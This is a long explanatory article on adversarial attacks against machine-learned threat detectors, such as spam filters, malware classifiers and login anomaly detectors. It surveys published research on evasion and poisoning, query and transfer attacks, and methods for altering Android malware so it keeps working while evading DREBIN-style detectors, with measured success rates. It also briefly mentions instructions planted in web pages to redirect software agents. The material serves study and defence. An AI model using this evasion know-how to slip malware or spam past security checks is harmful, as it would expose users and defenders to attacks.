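# Adversarial inputs against machine-learned threat detectors, and why the detectors misjudge activity between parties

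## What does a learned threat detector do, and how can it be wrong?

A threat detector is software that sorts files, logins, emails, payments or network connections into harmful and harmless. It blocks the items it flags or passes them to a person. Engineers still write many of the sorting rules by hand, but security products now often also contain a learned detector, which is a model trained on examples to score how likely an object or event is to be malicious. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first major work on fooling such models to 2004, when researchers got spam past learned filters by making a few wording changes that kept the message readable. Learned detectors also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Both problems start in the steps between receiving an object and raising an alert.

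### From a file to an alert

A model works on a list of numbers, called features, so the first step in checking a downloaded Windows program is to convert it into such a list. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset covering 3.2 million malicious and benign files, reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. Some count how often each byte value occurs in the file. Others record sizes and addresses from the file's headers, or the presence of 76 strings and text patterns that may hint at what the program does. Another group describes the digital signature, including how many certificates it has, whether the publisher signed its own certificate, and how far the certificate's date is from the compilation date. Another 88 features track the errors and warnings a parser produces when it reads the file, because malware packed or altered after compiling often fails to parse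 cleanly.

This step does not run the program. Two programs with the same 2,568 numbers get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. Researchers call the lists of numbers the feature space and the real programs, packets or emails the problem space. The distinction matters to an attacker, who can edit only the program and can't be sure that the numbers will change as intended.

The model then combines the features into a score. Joyce and colleagues train their model with LightGBM, software that builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and the outputs of all the trees add up to one number. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes the final step in general form. The model computes a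 score g(x) for the feature list x, and the detector labels the object malicious when g(x) is zero or more. This cut-off, the threshold, is a choice. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. On files that first appeared in the twelve weeks after its training period, the EMBER2024 model caught 94.48 per cent of the malware at a threshold that also flagged 1 per cent of the benign files.

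The 94.48 per cent figure depends on what counts as malware, and here the labels come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if five or more products without known business ties flagged it. For suspected benign files, they waited at least 30 days after the file first appeared, so that vendors had time to catch up, and labelled it benign if no product flagged it. Malware that every product still missed was therefore labelled benign. They left files between the two limits out of both the training and test sets, so the figure covers only the clearer cases. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn against excluding such files from test data in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*.

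A login to a work account goes through the same stages, but with far less data. According to Microsoft's documentation, one check in Entra ID Protection, its service for spotting compromised accounts, compares each sign-in's internet address, network, location, device and browser with the user's own history. For a new user, the check stays off for at least five days while the system gathers that history. Microsoft then uses machine learning to assign a risk level of low, medium or high, based on how confident it is that someone unauthorised knows the user's credentials. The customer decides which level triggers a response, such as requiring a second proof of identity or a new password.

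Some security teams set the threshold according to how many alerts their analysts have time to review. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), which detects suspicious logins between machines inside a company, scores chains of logins and lets the organisation choose how many alerts its analysts will receive.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The EMBER2024 model is a supervised classifier. It was trained on labelled examples of malware and benign software, and it scores a new file by patterns that separated the two. Entra's check for unfamiliar sign-ins is an anomaly detector, which learns from a record of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. A signature is a stored pattern that identifies a known threat, such as the fingerprint of a particular malicious file, and involves no learning.

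Products mix these methods. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal use signatures to match known threats, and machine learning and heuristics (rules of thumb) to detect new or altered malware. Entra always assigns a high risk level when a user's password turns up in a breach or a sign-in comes from an address that belongs to a known criminal group, because Microsoft treats either one as proof. It can rate an unfamiliar sign-in as low, medium or high risk.

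These detectors therefore make different mistakes. A signature rarely raises a false alarm, but it cannot detect a threat that nobody has catalogued. A classifier can recognise malware similar to the malware in its training data, but it becomes less reliable as the similarity decreases. An anomaly detector can in principle catch a new kind of attack, but it measures rarity, and many rare events are harmless. Ho and colleagues had fifteen months of logins at Dropbox, with a median of about 4,100 a day after they removed automated and meaningless entries. A detector that raised an alert for every login along a route with no recent precedent would have produced more than 24,000 alerts.

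### Counting the errors

Arp and colleagues give an illustration with one malicious case for every hundred benign ones, and a detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious cases while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the benign. In counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 99 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 99 out of 199, or about 50 per cent. Unlike the two rates, precision falls as malicious cases become rarer. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.66 here.

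Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99 per cent (9,999 out of 10,100). A detector that never flagged anything would get 10,000 right, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector of rare events.

### Two kinds of failure

Arp and colleagues also tested a case without tampering. They trained and tested a detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play, Google's official app shop, and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app shops. They then repeated the experiment, replacing the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. With the features of DREBIN, an established Android malware detector, recall fell from 96.4 to 84.6 per cent. With a second set of features, it fell from 88.3 to 73.4 per cent. Accuracy with the DREBIN features fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless in both mixtures.

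Part of that fall may simply mean that malware capable of getting into Google Play is harder to recognise. But the address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict, which shows that the model was to some extent distinguishing between app stores. A spurious feature like this one predicts the label in the training data only by accident. A detector that relies on it does well on its own test data but misses malware wherever the accident no longer holds. The conditions for this are common. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 90 per cent used data that, at least in part, did not properly represent the real problem.

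Evasion is a different failure because it requires an attacker, who changes a malicious input so that a trained model classifies it as benign. The result is an adversarial input, which the model misjudges but which still does what the attacker wants. Spammers misspelled the words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of ordinary mail. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers moved the message into an attached picture, and when filters began to extract text from pictures, spammers covered the pictures with random noise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places evasion at the deployment stage, after training. It excludes plain inaccuracy, which can cause failures with no adversary present.

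In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to make errors. Biggio and Roli cite an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker filled spam with words from ordinary mail. After training on that spam, the filter began to reject legitimate email. Poisoning requires some control over the training data, while evasion works against the trained model as it is.

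Evasion and untampered failure can both occur in regions that the training data do not cover. Training adjusts g(x) to fit the training examples, so it barely constrains the score where there are none. Biggio and Roli point out that such a region can be assigned to either class without substantially increasing training error. If a new kind of program falls in one of these regions, the detector may flag it even though it is harmless, or pass it even though it is malware. An attacker can also search for these regions deliberately. Biggio and Roli call the inputs that end up in them blind-spot evasion points.

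Relying on a blind spot is somewhat risky, though, because an attacker who has only an estimate of the model cannot trust it where data are sparse. Biggio and colleagues therefore argue that it is better to make the malware look ordinary by moving it toward parts of the feature space with many legitimate examples. The defender can address blind spots by rejecting anything far from the training data, but this also rejects some legitimate inputs. Rejecting distant inputs doesn't help when the features of a malicious input match those of benign ones. Biggio and Roli note that no learning algorithm can then separate them, so the detector needs better features.

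When malware gets past a detector in practice, it is often hard to tell which failure was responsible. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. They scored their model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 on the set containing the missed files. Some of that drop occurs because this score tends to fall when malicious files are rarer, and they make up half of the ordinary set but only about one in fifty files in the harder one. But the model still scored 0.90 on a third test, where the malware came from families absent from the training data and made up less than one in a hundred files, so the missed files really are harder to detect. The labels don't record whether their makers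 had tuned them against detectors or had merely written something unusual.

### Activity between parties

Detectors often have to assess activity between parties, meaning logins, connections, messages or payments in which one computer, person, account or software agent acts towards another. The same act can be harmless or harmful depending on who is behind it and why, whereas a malicious file contains the code that does the harm.

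The same activity between two parties can be legitimate or malicious. When one office computer logs in to another, an administrator may be repairing a server, or an intruder with the administrator's password may be trying to reach data that the first computer could not open. Ho and colleagues use the standard term lateral movement for an attacker's moves between machines inside an organisation. An email from a colleague's account asking the recipient to pay an invoice may come from the colleague or from someone who has taken over the mailbox. A bank customer who transfers money to a new payee may be paying a builder or a fraudster with a convincing story. A software agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf and often runs on a language model, may ask another agent for a document because the user wants it or because an outsider planted the request in a web page that the agent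 read. Microsoft already lists risk detections for AI agents separately from those for people, as a preview feature.

The records of such events contain little detail. Each login in the Dropbox data has a time, a username, the two machines and a few facts about them, such as whose laptop it is. A thief with a working password can leave the same entries as the account's owner. The features of a harmful event may therefore match those of a harmless one even if nobody has crafted an adversarial input. When they match, any evidence that separates the two has to come from outside the record, for instance from earlier logins or from what the account's owner is allowed to access.

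## How does an attacker find a change that flips the verdict?

The spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004 added up evidence word by word. Naive Bayes, then the most popular design, uses past mail to estimate how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. The logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is the word's weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch and add words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well this works.

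The spammer has to know which words to add. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts two attempts from 2004 to beat a naive Bayes filter called POPFile. In the first, adding random words barely helped, and only 0.04 per cent of the padded messages got through. Lowd and Meek found that a random dictionary word made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. In Graham-Cumming's other attempt, each message carried a remote image that let the sender detect whether it had arrived, and Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the added words from the messages that did. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this yielded a small set of words that could get a spam message through. The method was hardly practical, and the sender gets no feedback if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

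Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, assumed a much better informed spammer who knows every weight in the filter. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer wants the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold. If the penalties differ, finding that set is as hard as the knapsack problem (packing the most value into a limited bag), though a computer can get as close to the best answer as needed. If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer adds the words with the most negative weights first. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

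### The search as an optimisation problem

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, state the problem in a form that covers programs as well as emails. With g for the malicious score, as before, it reads:

choose d to minimise g(x + d), subject to d ∈ Ω

Here x is the malicious object's original feature list. The change d is a list of the same length, with a zero for every feature the attacker doesn't change, so x + d is the modified feature list. Ω (omega) is the set of changes that the domain allows. The attack succeeds if g(x + d) is below zero.

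Attackers have a reason to push the score further than just below the detection threshold. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can catch an input that barely evades detection by moving the threshold slightly. Pierazzi and colleagues let the attacker set a margin, so an attack counts as a success only if the score falls below a chosen negative number.

Attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors differ mostly in Ω. In an image, each pixel value must stay between 0 and 255, and researchers usually cap the size of the whole change so that the picture still looks the same to a person. A malicious program can look different as long as it still runs and does its work. Removing a call to the operating system may break the program, but adding a call that has no effect won't. Many attacks on malware detectors therefore only add features, so no entry of d may be negative.

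Biggio and colleagues faced the same restriction with PDF documents, where their features were counts of the keywords that mark each type of embedded object. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document. They therefore allowed the counts only to increase, and they capped the total number of added keywords to represent the attacker's limited effort.

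### A linear example

A hypothetical detector adds up weights for the features present in a program, subtracts 1.0, and labels the program malicious if the result is above zero. A piece of malware has three suspicious features, weighted +1.2, +0.9 and +1.5. The attacker can't remove them without losing the functions they reflect, but can add four features that are common in harmless software.

| Change | Weight | Score afterwards |
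|---|---:|---:|
| None (1.2 + 0.9 + 1.5 − 1.0) | | 2.6 |
| Add a harmless feature | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Add another | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Add another | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Add another | −0.5 | −0.3 |

In the notation above, x is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and d is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The program behaves as before, but the detector now passes it. The attack works because the score is a sum, so enough harmless evidence can cancel any amount of harmful evidence. It succeeds only narrowly, since three additions would have failed, and a defender could catch the program again by moving the threshold to −0.4, though this would cause more false alarms.

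Biggio and colleagues found that a real linear detector was about as easy to beat. They trained it on PDFs from a set of 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and set the threshold so that it flagged 0.5 per cent of the benign ones. Almost every malicious file evaded the detector once 5 to 10 keywords were added. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, because in a linear model the keyword that helps the attacker most remains the best choice until its count reaches the permitted maximum.

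### White-box attacks with gradients

In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so there is no fixed list of weights. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can instead calculate the gradient, which gives how fast the score would change if each feature increased slightly from its current value. These rates work like weights, but only near the current input.

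In the attack that Biggio and colleagues first presented in 2013, the attacker uses the gradient to take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step breaks one of the limits, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of what the limits allow. The attacker then recalculates the gradient and steps again, repeating this until the score stops falling. Keyword counts can change only by whole numbers, so for these the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the gradient.

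This can get stuck. Far from the boundary between the two classes, a neural network's score may be almost flat, leaving the gradient close to zero and the attacker with no direction to follow. In the PDF tests, the search stalled within a few steps on most malicious files, and the networks seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues got around this by adding a term that draws the input towards ordinary files. The attacker now minimises

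g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where x stands for the input as the attacker changes it. The sum runs over n benign examples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is large when x is close to an example and fades with distance, h sets how quickly it fades, and λ sets how much the whole term counts. Even where g is flat, this term still has a slope.

With this mimicry term, the attack evaded the networks far more often, so much of their apparent strength had come from a weak attack. The term lowered the success rate against the linear detector, which the plain attack already beat, because the route past ordinary files is longer and uses up more of the permitted changes. Biggio and colleagues also show the effect by altering a handwritten 3 so that a classifier misreads it as a 7. The altered image hardly resembles a 7 without the term, but looks like a mixture of the two digits with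 it.

Gradients don't directly help an attacker against decision trees, such as those in the EMBER2024 malware model. A tree's output jumps when a feature crosses a cut-off and is constant in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Biggio and colleagues expected that other search methods could replace gradients. With any method, the attacker must still turn the resulting feature values into a working program.

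### Black-box attacks with queries

An attacker who can't see inside the model may still be able to submit inputs and see the verdicts. Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer can learn which words help a message pass a filter from yes-or-no verdicts alone. Their method starts with one message the filter accepts and one it blocks. The spammer removes words from the accepted message, then adds words from the blocked one, testing after each change until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks. Any word that gets it through has a negative weight.

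A longer version of the search also ranks the good words. The spammer adds a word typical of spam to the barely blocked message, then tests each good word in it separately. The message gets through only if the good word outweighs the added spam word. Repeating this with other spam words identifies the strongest good words.

Lowd and Meek tested both versions on two filters trained on 500,000 labelled messages from Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through, and includes the best result from guessing without queries for comparison.

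| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Queries | Maximum entropy: words | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but a spammer who could send queries needed far fewer words to get past it. The filter gave some words very large negative weights, and the spammer's search found those words. Whether 60,000 queries are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

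Attackers can also use queries to reconstruct the detector. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give efficient procedures for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and test them on spam data.

These methods depend on each word having the same effect in every message. When features interact, attackers need a more general search. A genetic algorithm makes many altered copies of an input, submits them all, keeps those with the lowest scores, then combines and alters those and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a program tries changes in sequence and receives a reward when the score falls or the verdict flips. Training is long and takes many queries, but the program learns which changes tend to work and may then need few queries for each new file. In both cases the attacker can alter the real file without knowing which features the detector uses.

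Both searches work much better if the detector returns a score. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker can't tell a copy that nearly got through from one that was far from doing so. Lowd and Meek make the same criticism of Graham-Cumming's method, since the spammer learns very little from it if the filter blocks every message. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) mentions a different use of evolution, in which researchers used genetic programming to breed small tree-shaped programs, then used these readable trees to guide their evasion of intrusion detectors.

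### Transfer attacks

Sending the detector thousands of queries may alert the defender. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute for the detector, called a surrogate, searches for an input that fools it, and submits only that adversarial input to the real detector.

Biggio and colleagues tried this with an attacker who knew the features and the type of model but had neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker trained the surrogate on 100 PDFs, a fifth of the number used for the real detector, and labelled them with the real detector's verdicts. The attack worked only slightly less often than with full knowledge. The detector classified nearly all of the files correctly, so the attack worked about as well with their true labels and the labelling queries were unnecessary. The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the surrogate used the right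 features and the right type of model, and its files came from the same collection as the detector's.

The attack without queries in Lowd and Meek's table is closer to what an outsider could manage. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more often each appeared in public English text than in a public archive of spam, which is roughly how naive Bayes calculates its weights. Which source of English text worked better depended on the filter. With words from Reuters news articles, getting half the blocked spam through took 112 added words for naive Bayes and 735 for the maximum entropy filter. With words from old internet discussion groups, it took 257 for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. A spammer with no feedback would not have known which list to use.

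Transfer can work because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. How much of transfer this explains depends on why adversarial inputs exist, which researchers still disagree about.

### Why adversarial inputs exist

Most research on this question uses images, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip a confident and correct verdict. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to models behaving almost linearly across many input dimensions. Suppose a linear model has n features whose weights have an average size of m, and an attacker shifts every feature by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Every shift then pushes the score the same way, so the score moves by εmn in total. With ε at 0.01 and m at 0.5, ten features move the score by 0.05,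 while 10,000 features move it by 50. Random shifts of the same size would largely cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. They argue that neural networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. If so, a single gradient calculation should be enough to attack them. Their fast gradient sign method takes the sign of each entry in the gradient of the model's error, multiplies it by ε, and adds the result to the image. It made one neural network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. The theory may also explain why the same altered input can fool different models, since models with similar weights have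 similar weak directions.

Later measurements show that networks are less linear around each input than Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many bends close to an input, with more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also counts against part of their account, because it reports that linear classifiers aren't always vulnerable to adversarial examples. The argument about dimensions may still hold, since small changes can add up along a path with many bends as long as the score keeps moving the same way overall.

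The linear account also doesn't explain why models give weight to features that are so easy to change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these features do predict the answer. They write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. Many useful features are not robust, but ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses them as readily as robust ones.

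To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made small adversarial changes to training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, so that an existing model assigned each picture to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled each picture with that class. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog", with only the adversarial change connecting it to dogs. When the wrong labels were random, a new model trained on these pictures classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training.

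In a stricter version, every class received the label of one particular other class, so a model that relied on what people see would have learned consistently wrong answers. The new model still scored 43.7 per cent, so the adversarial changes must have contained patterns that help classify ordinary images.

Good words fit this description. A word typical of legitimate mail predicts legitimate mail until a spammer adds it. The same is true of the keywords that Biggio and colleagues' attack added most often, which occur mainly in legitimate PDFs but are easy to insert. Unlike a spurious feature, such as the app-store address in the Android test, a fragile feature keeps working on new data as long as nobody tampers with it, so more representative training data would not remove it.

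Ilyas and colleagues also found support for their account of transfer. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, whose adversarial changes came from one model. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by that model's adversarial inputs, as expected if they had picked up the same fragile features as the model.

Some adversarial inputs exploit a quirk of one model rather than a pattern in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these adversarial bugs in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To identify them, they attacked one model and tested the resulting inputs on four others with the same design and training data but different random starting points. An input that exploits a pattern in the data should affect the other models too, while a bug should hardly affect them. When the attack could change each pixel by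 at most 3 of 255 brightness steps, about 40 per cent of the successful inputs barely affected the other models. At 8 steps, the share was 0.2 per cent. At least for images, an input is therefore more likely to transfer if the attacker makes a larger change than is needed to fool the surrogate.

Small changes to the image also disabled most of the bugs. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial images designed to fool one model but not others, then applied mild crops, rotations and colour shifts. About 86 per cent of the images returned to their correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

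A more recent theory traces adversarial inputs to how networks store what they learn. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but the directions that stand for those concepts must then overlap, which is called superposition, and a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap in synthetic models and found that it was enough to create adversarial inputs. The attacks that a standard search found matched those that the geometry predicted. Models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which would also explain why attacks transfer between models. Earlier the same year, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link in toy models and in ResNet18, a standard image network, and concluded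 that superposition is at least one of the causes. Superposition cannot be necessary in every case, because the linear spam filters stored a separate weight for each word and attackers could still get past them by adding good words.

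## How is that change made in a program that still works?

A program is harder to alter than an email, where a spammer can add a word, know which feature will change, and keep the sales pitch intact. In *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, Park and Yener (2020) compare programs with pictures, which also consist of bytes. Changing a pixel always gives a slightly different picture, but changing one byte of a program's code can create an invalid instruction or pass the wrong value to a function. The program may then crash, or run without doing what the attacker wanted.

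The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a program whose features match a list of numbers that fools the model. Many programs may match, though most would be useless to the attacker, or none may match. For example, if the list makes one byte value more common without making any other rarer or the file longer, no file can match it. Attacks on images avoid the problem because the attacker can follow the gradient back to the individual pixels. A malware detector's features usually come from parsing and counting, which give no gradient to follow. Park and Yener point out that many published attacks on malware detectors stop at the list of numbers, which poses no immediate threat.

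### Constraints and side effects

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack in the problem space as a search over changes to the program itself, under four constraints:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered program still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint by a set of tests that both programs must pass. The guarantee is only as good as the tests.
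- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any cleaning before the model sees the object, such as deleting code that can never run.

An attack can meet some of these requirements and fail others. One earlier attack on Android malware only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its parts and requests permissions. The malware kept working, but Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could detect and remove permissions that no code used.

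Meeting the constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. To add one call to the operating system, the attacker may also have to add code that prepares its parameters and the libraries it depends on, and the detector may have features for those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them η (eta). If z is the original program, T is the sequence of changes, and φ (phi) is the step that turns a program into features, the attacker's problem becomes:

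choose T to minimise g(φ(T(z))) = g(x + d + η), subject to T(z) meeting all four constraints

The search chose d because it lowers the score, but η follows no particular direction, so it may help the attacker or cancel the gain. The same addition can have different side effects in different programs. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that for software an attacker generally can't calculate η exactly in advance.

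If no permitted change d to the feature list gets it past the detector, then provably no permitted change to the program will either. The converse does not hold, because a successful d may not correspond to any program. A corresponding program is guaranteed to exist only if the attacker can make every permitted change to the feature values without side effects, as with the pixels of an image.

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack copies code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Each copy contains a feature typical of harmless apps and the code that feature depends on. The copied code never runs because it sits behind a condition that is always false, but program analysis can't easily resolve that condition, and the detector still counts the code's features. To estimate the side effects of adding each piece of code, they first put it into a nearly empty app and recorded which features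 appeared.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack against two detectors, DREBIN and SecSVM, using malware from a collection of about 170,000 apps. SecSVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Every app that the copying tool processed without errors evaded detection. These apps made up between 73.3 and 89.5 per cent of the total, depending on the detector and on how far the attacker pushed the score. Pierazzi and colleagues relied on the design of the attack to preserve the malware's behaviour. Their only practical check was to install and run each app on an emulator, a software imitation of a phone.

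### Counting side effects in advance

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) retested this attack and several others, and found that many of the altered apps didn't work. Their own attack, also called DroidBreaker, makes much smaller changes. It can add single items, such as a permission, a web address or a call that never runs, and it can hide existing items by renaming components, encrypting text or making calls indirectly. Before the search begins, it discards any change that prevents the app from building.

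Small changes have few side effects, so Scano and colleagues could list those effects in advance in a matrix E, with a row for each feature and a column for each available change. An entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it removes it, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's choice is a list t, with a 1 for each change made and a 0 for each change left out. The new feature list is x + Et, where x is the original list. Because two changes may add the same feature, a correction then keeps every value within its allowed range.

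In a linear detector with weights w, each entry of wᵀE is the amount that one change moves the score, which equals the total weight of the features the change adds minus the total weight of those it removes. The attacker picks the changes with the most negative entries. For a neural network, the gradient replaces w.

Scano and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that has three features and a malicious app that has only the second, so x = (0, 1, 0). The attacker may make one of two changes. Hiding feature 2 removes its large weight from the score but also adds feature 3, whose weight cancels the reduction exactly. The other change lowers the score by 0.5, so wᵀE = (−0.5, 0). An attacker who looked only at the weight of feature 2 would hide it and leave the score unchanged.

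Pierazzi and colleagues had thought such a matrix was infeasible even for DREBIN. Scano and colleagues built it by simple text matching, which works because DREBIN's features are named items in the app, such as a particular permission or web address. Where the matrix can only be approximate, their attack tries one change at a time and drops any that don't help.

The white-box attack was tested on 100 malware samples that the detectors had caught, and it always evaded both detectors. It changed 1.0 features on average to evade DREBIN and 6.2 to evade SecSVM, which required more changes because its weights are more even. An idealised attack that edits the feature values directly, without having to keep a program working, needed just as many changes.

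Scano and colleagues repaired the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which then also evaded both detectors every time. It changed an average of 20.7 features for DREBIN and 26.6 for SecSVM. The attack's estimates before copying were lower, at 5.0 and 13.3, because they left out features that came in with the supporting code. In the apps themselves, it altered an average of 913.5 components and made the files 23.87 per cent larger, compared with 8.6 components and 0.17 per cent for DroidBreaker.

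### Testing whether the malware still works

Earlier researchers mostly used smoke tests, which check that an altered app builds, installs and perhaps starts. Scano and colleagues ran each altered app and its original for four minutes on a real phone, while a program worked through the app's screens in a fixed order. They recorded calls to security-related Android functions and checked the phone's log for crashes. To pass, an altered app had to make the calls recorded from the original and run none of the added calls.

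They applied the same tests to two other attacks. ADE, from 2020, also adds and hides single items. ADE produced no usable app from their samples, so they tested apps that its developers had released. AdvDroidZero, from 2023, copies code from harmless apps and works without knowledge of the model.

| Attack | Passed smoke test | Ran without errors in the log | Kept behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
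| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The original code of Pierazzi and colleagues built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against SecSVM, and none of the four ran. After the first repair, every app built and installed, but Android rejected faulty supporting code as soon as the app started. After the second repair removed that code, Scano and colleagues report that 32 of 50 apps kept their behaviour in their table of results, but 38 in their text. They attribute the remaining failures to the always-false conditions, which can still disturb how the app runs.

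This doesn't prove that the apps Pierazzi and colleagues made in 2019 never worked. Scano and colleagues found the code very sensitive to the versions of the Android tools around it, and they ran the apps on an Android 11 phone instead of an emulator. But an attacker would face the same problem with tool versions.

DroidBreaker's four failures probably overstate the damage it does. Two of the apps broke even when Scano and colleagues unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and in the other two the recording tool couldn't trace all the calls. The test also compares one run of the original app with one run of the altered app, so for any of these attacks, ordinary variation between runs may look like damage.

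### Attacking without knowledge of the model

DroidBreaker can also work from the detector's scores alone, using a genetic algorithm. It first makes up to six queries to find which kinds of change affect the score most, then searches among those. Scano and colleagues allowed 40 queries per app and compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero on two collections, one with test apps from 2018 and the other with test apps from 2020 to 2022. They used four detectors on the older collection and three on the newer.

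| | DroidBreaker | AdvDroidZero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average evasion after 10 queries, older apps | 96% | 68.5% |
| Average evasion after 10 queries, newer apps | 85.3% | 11.3% |
| Range across detectors after 40 queries | 85–100% | 30–93% |
| The same range, counting only working apps | 78–92% | 17–53% |

Scano and colleagues estimated the last row by multiplying each evasion rate by the share of apps that had kept their behaviour. An attacker who doesn't know the model makes less precise changes. DroidBreaker altered about 330 components per app here, compared with 8.6 in the white-box attack, though AdvDroidZero altered thousands.

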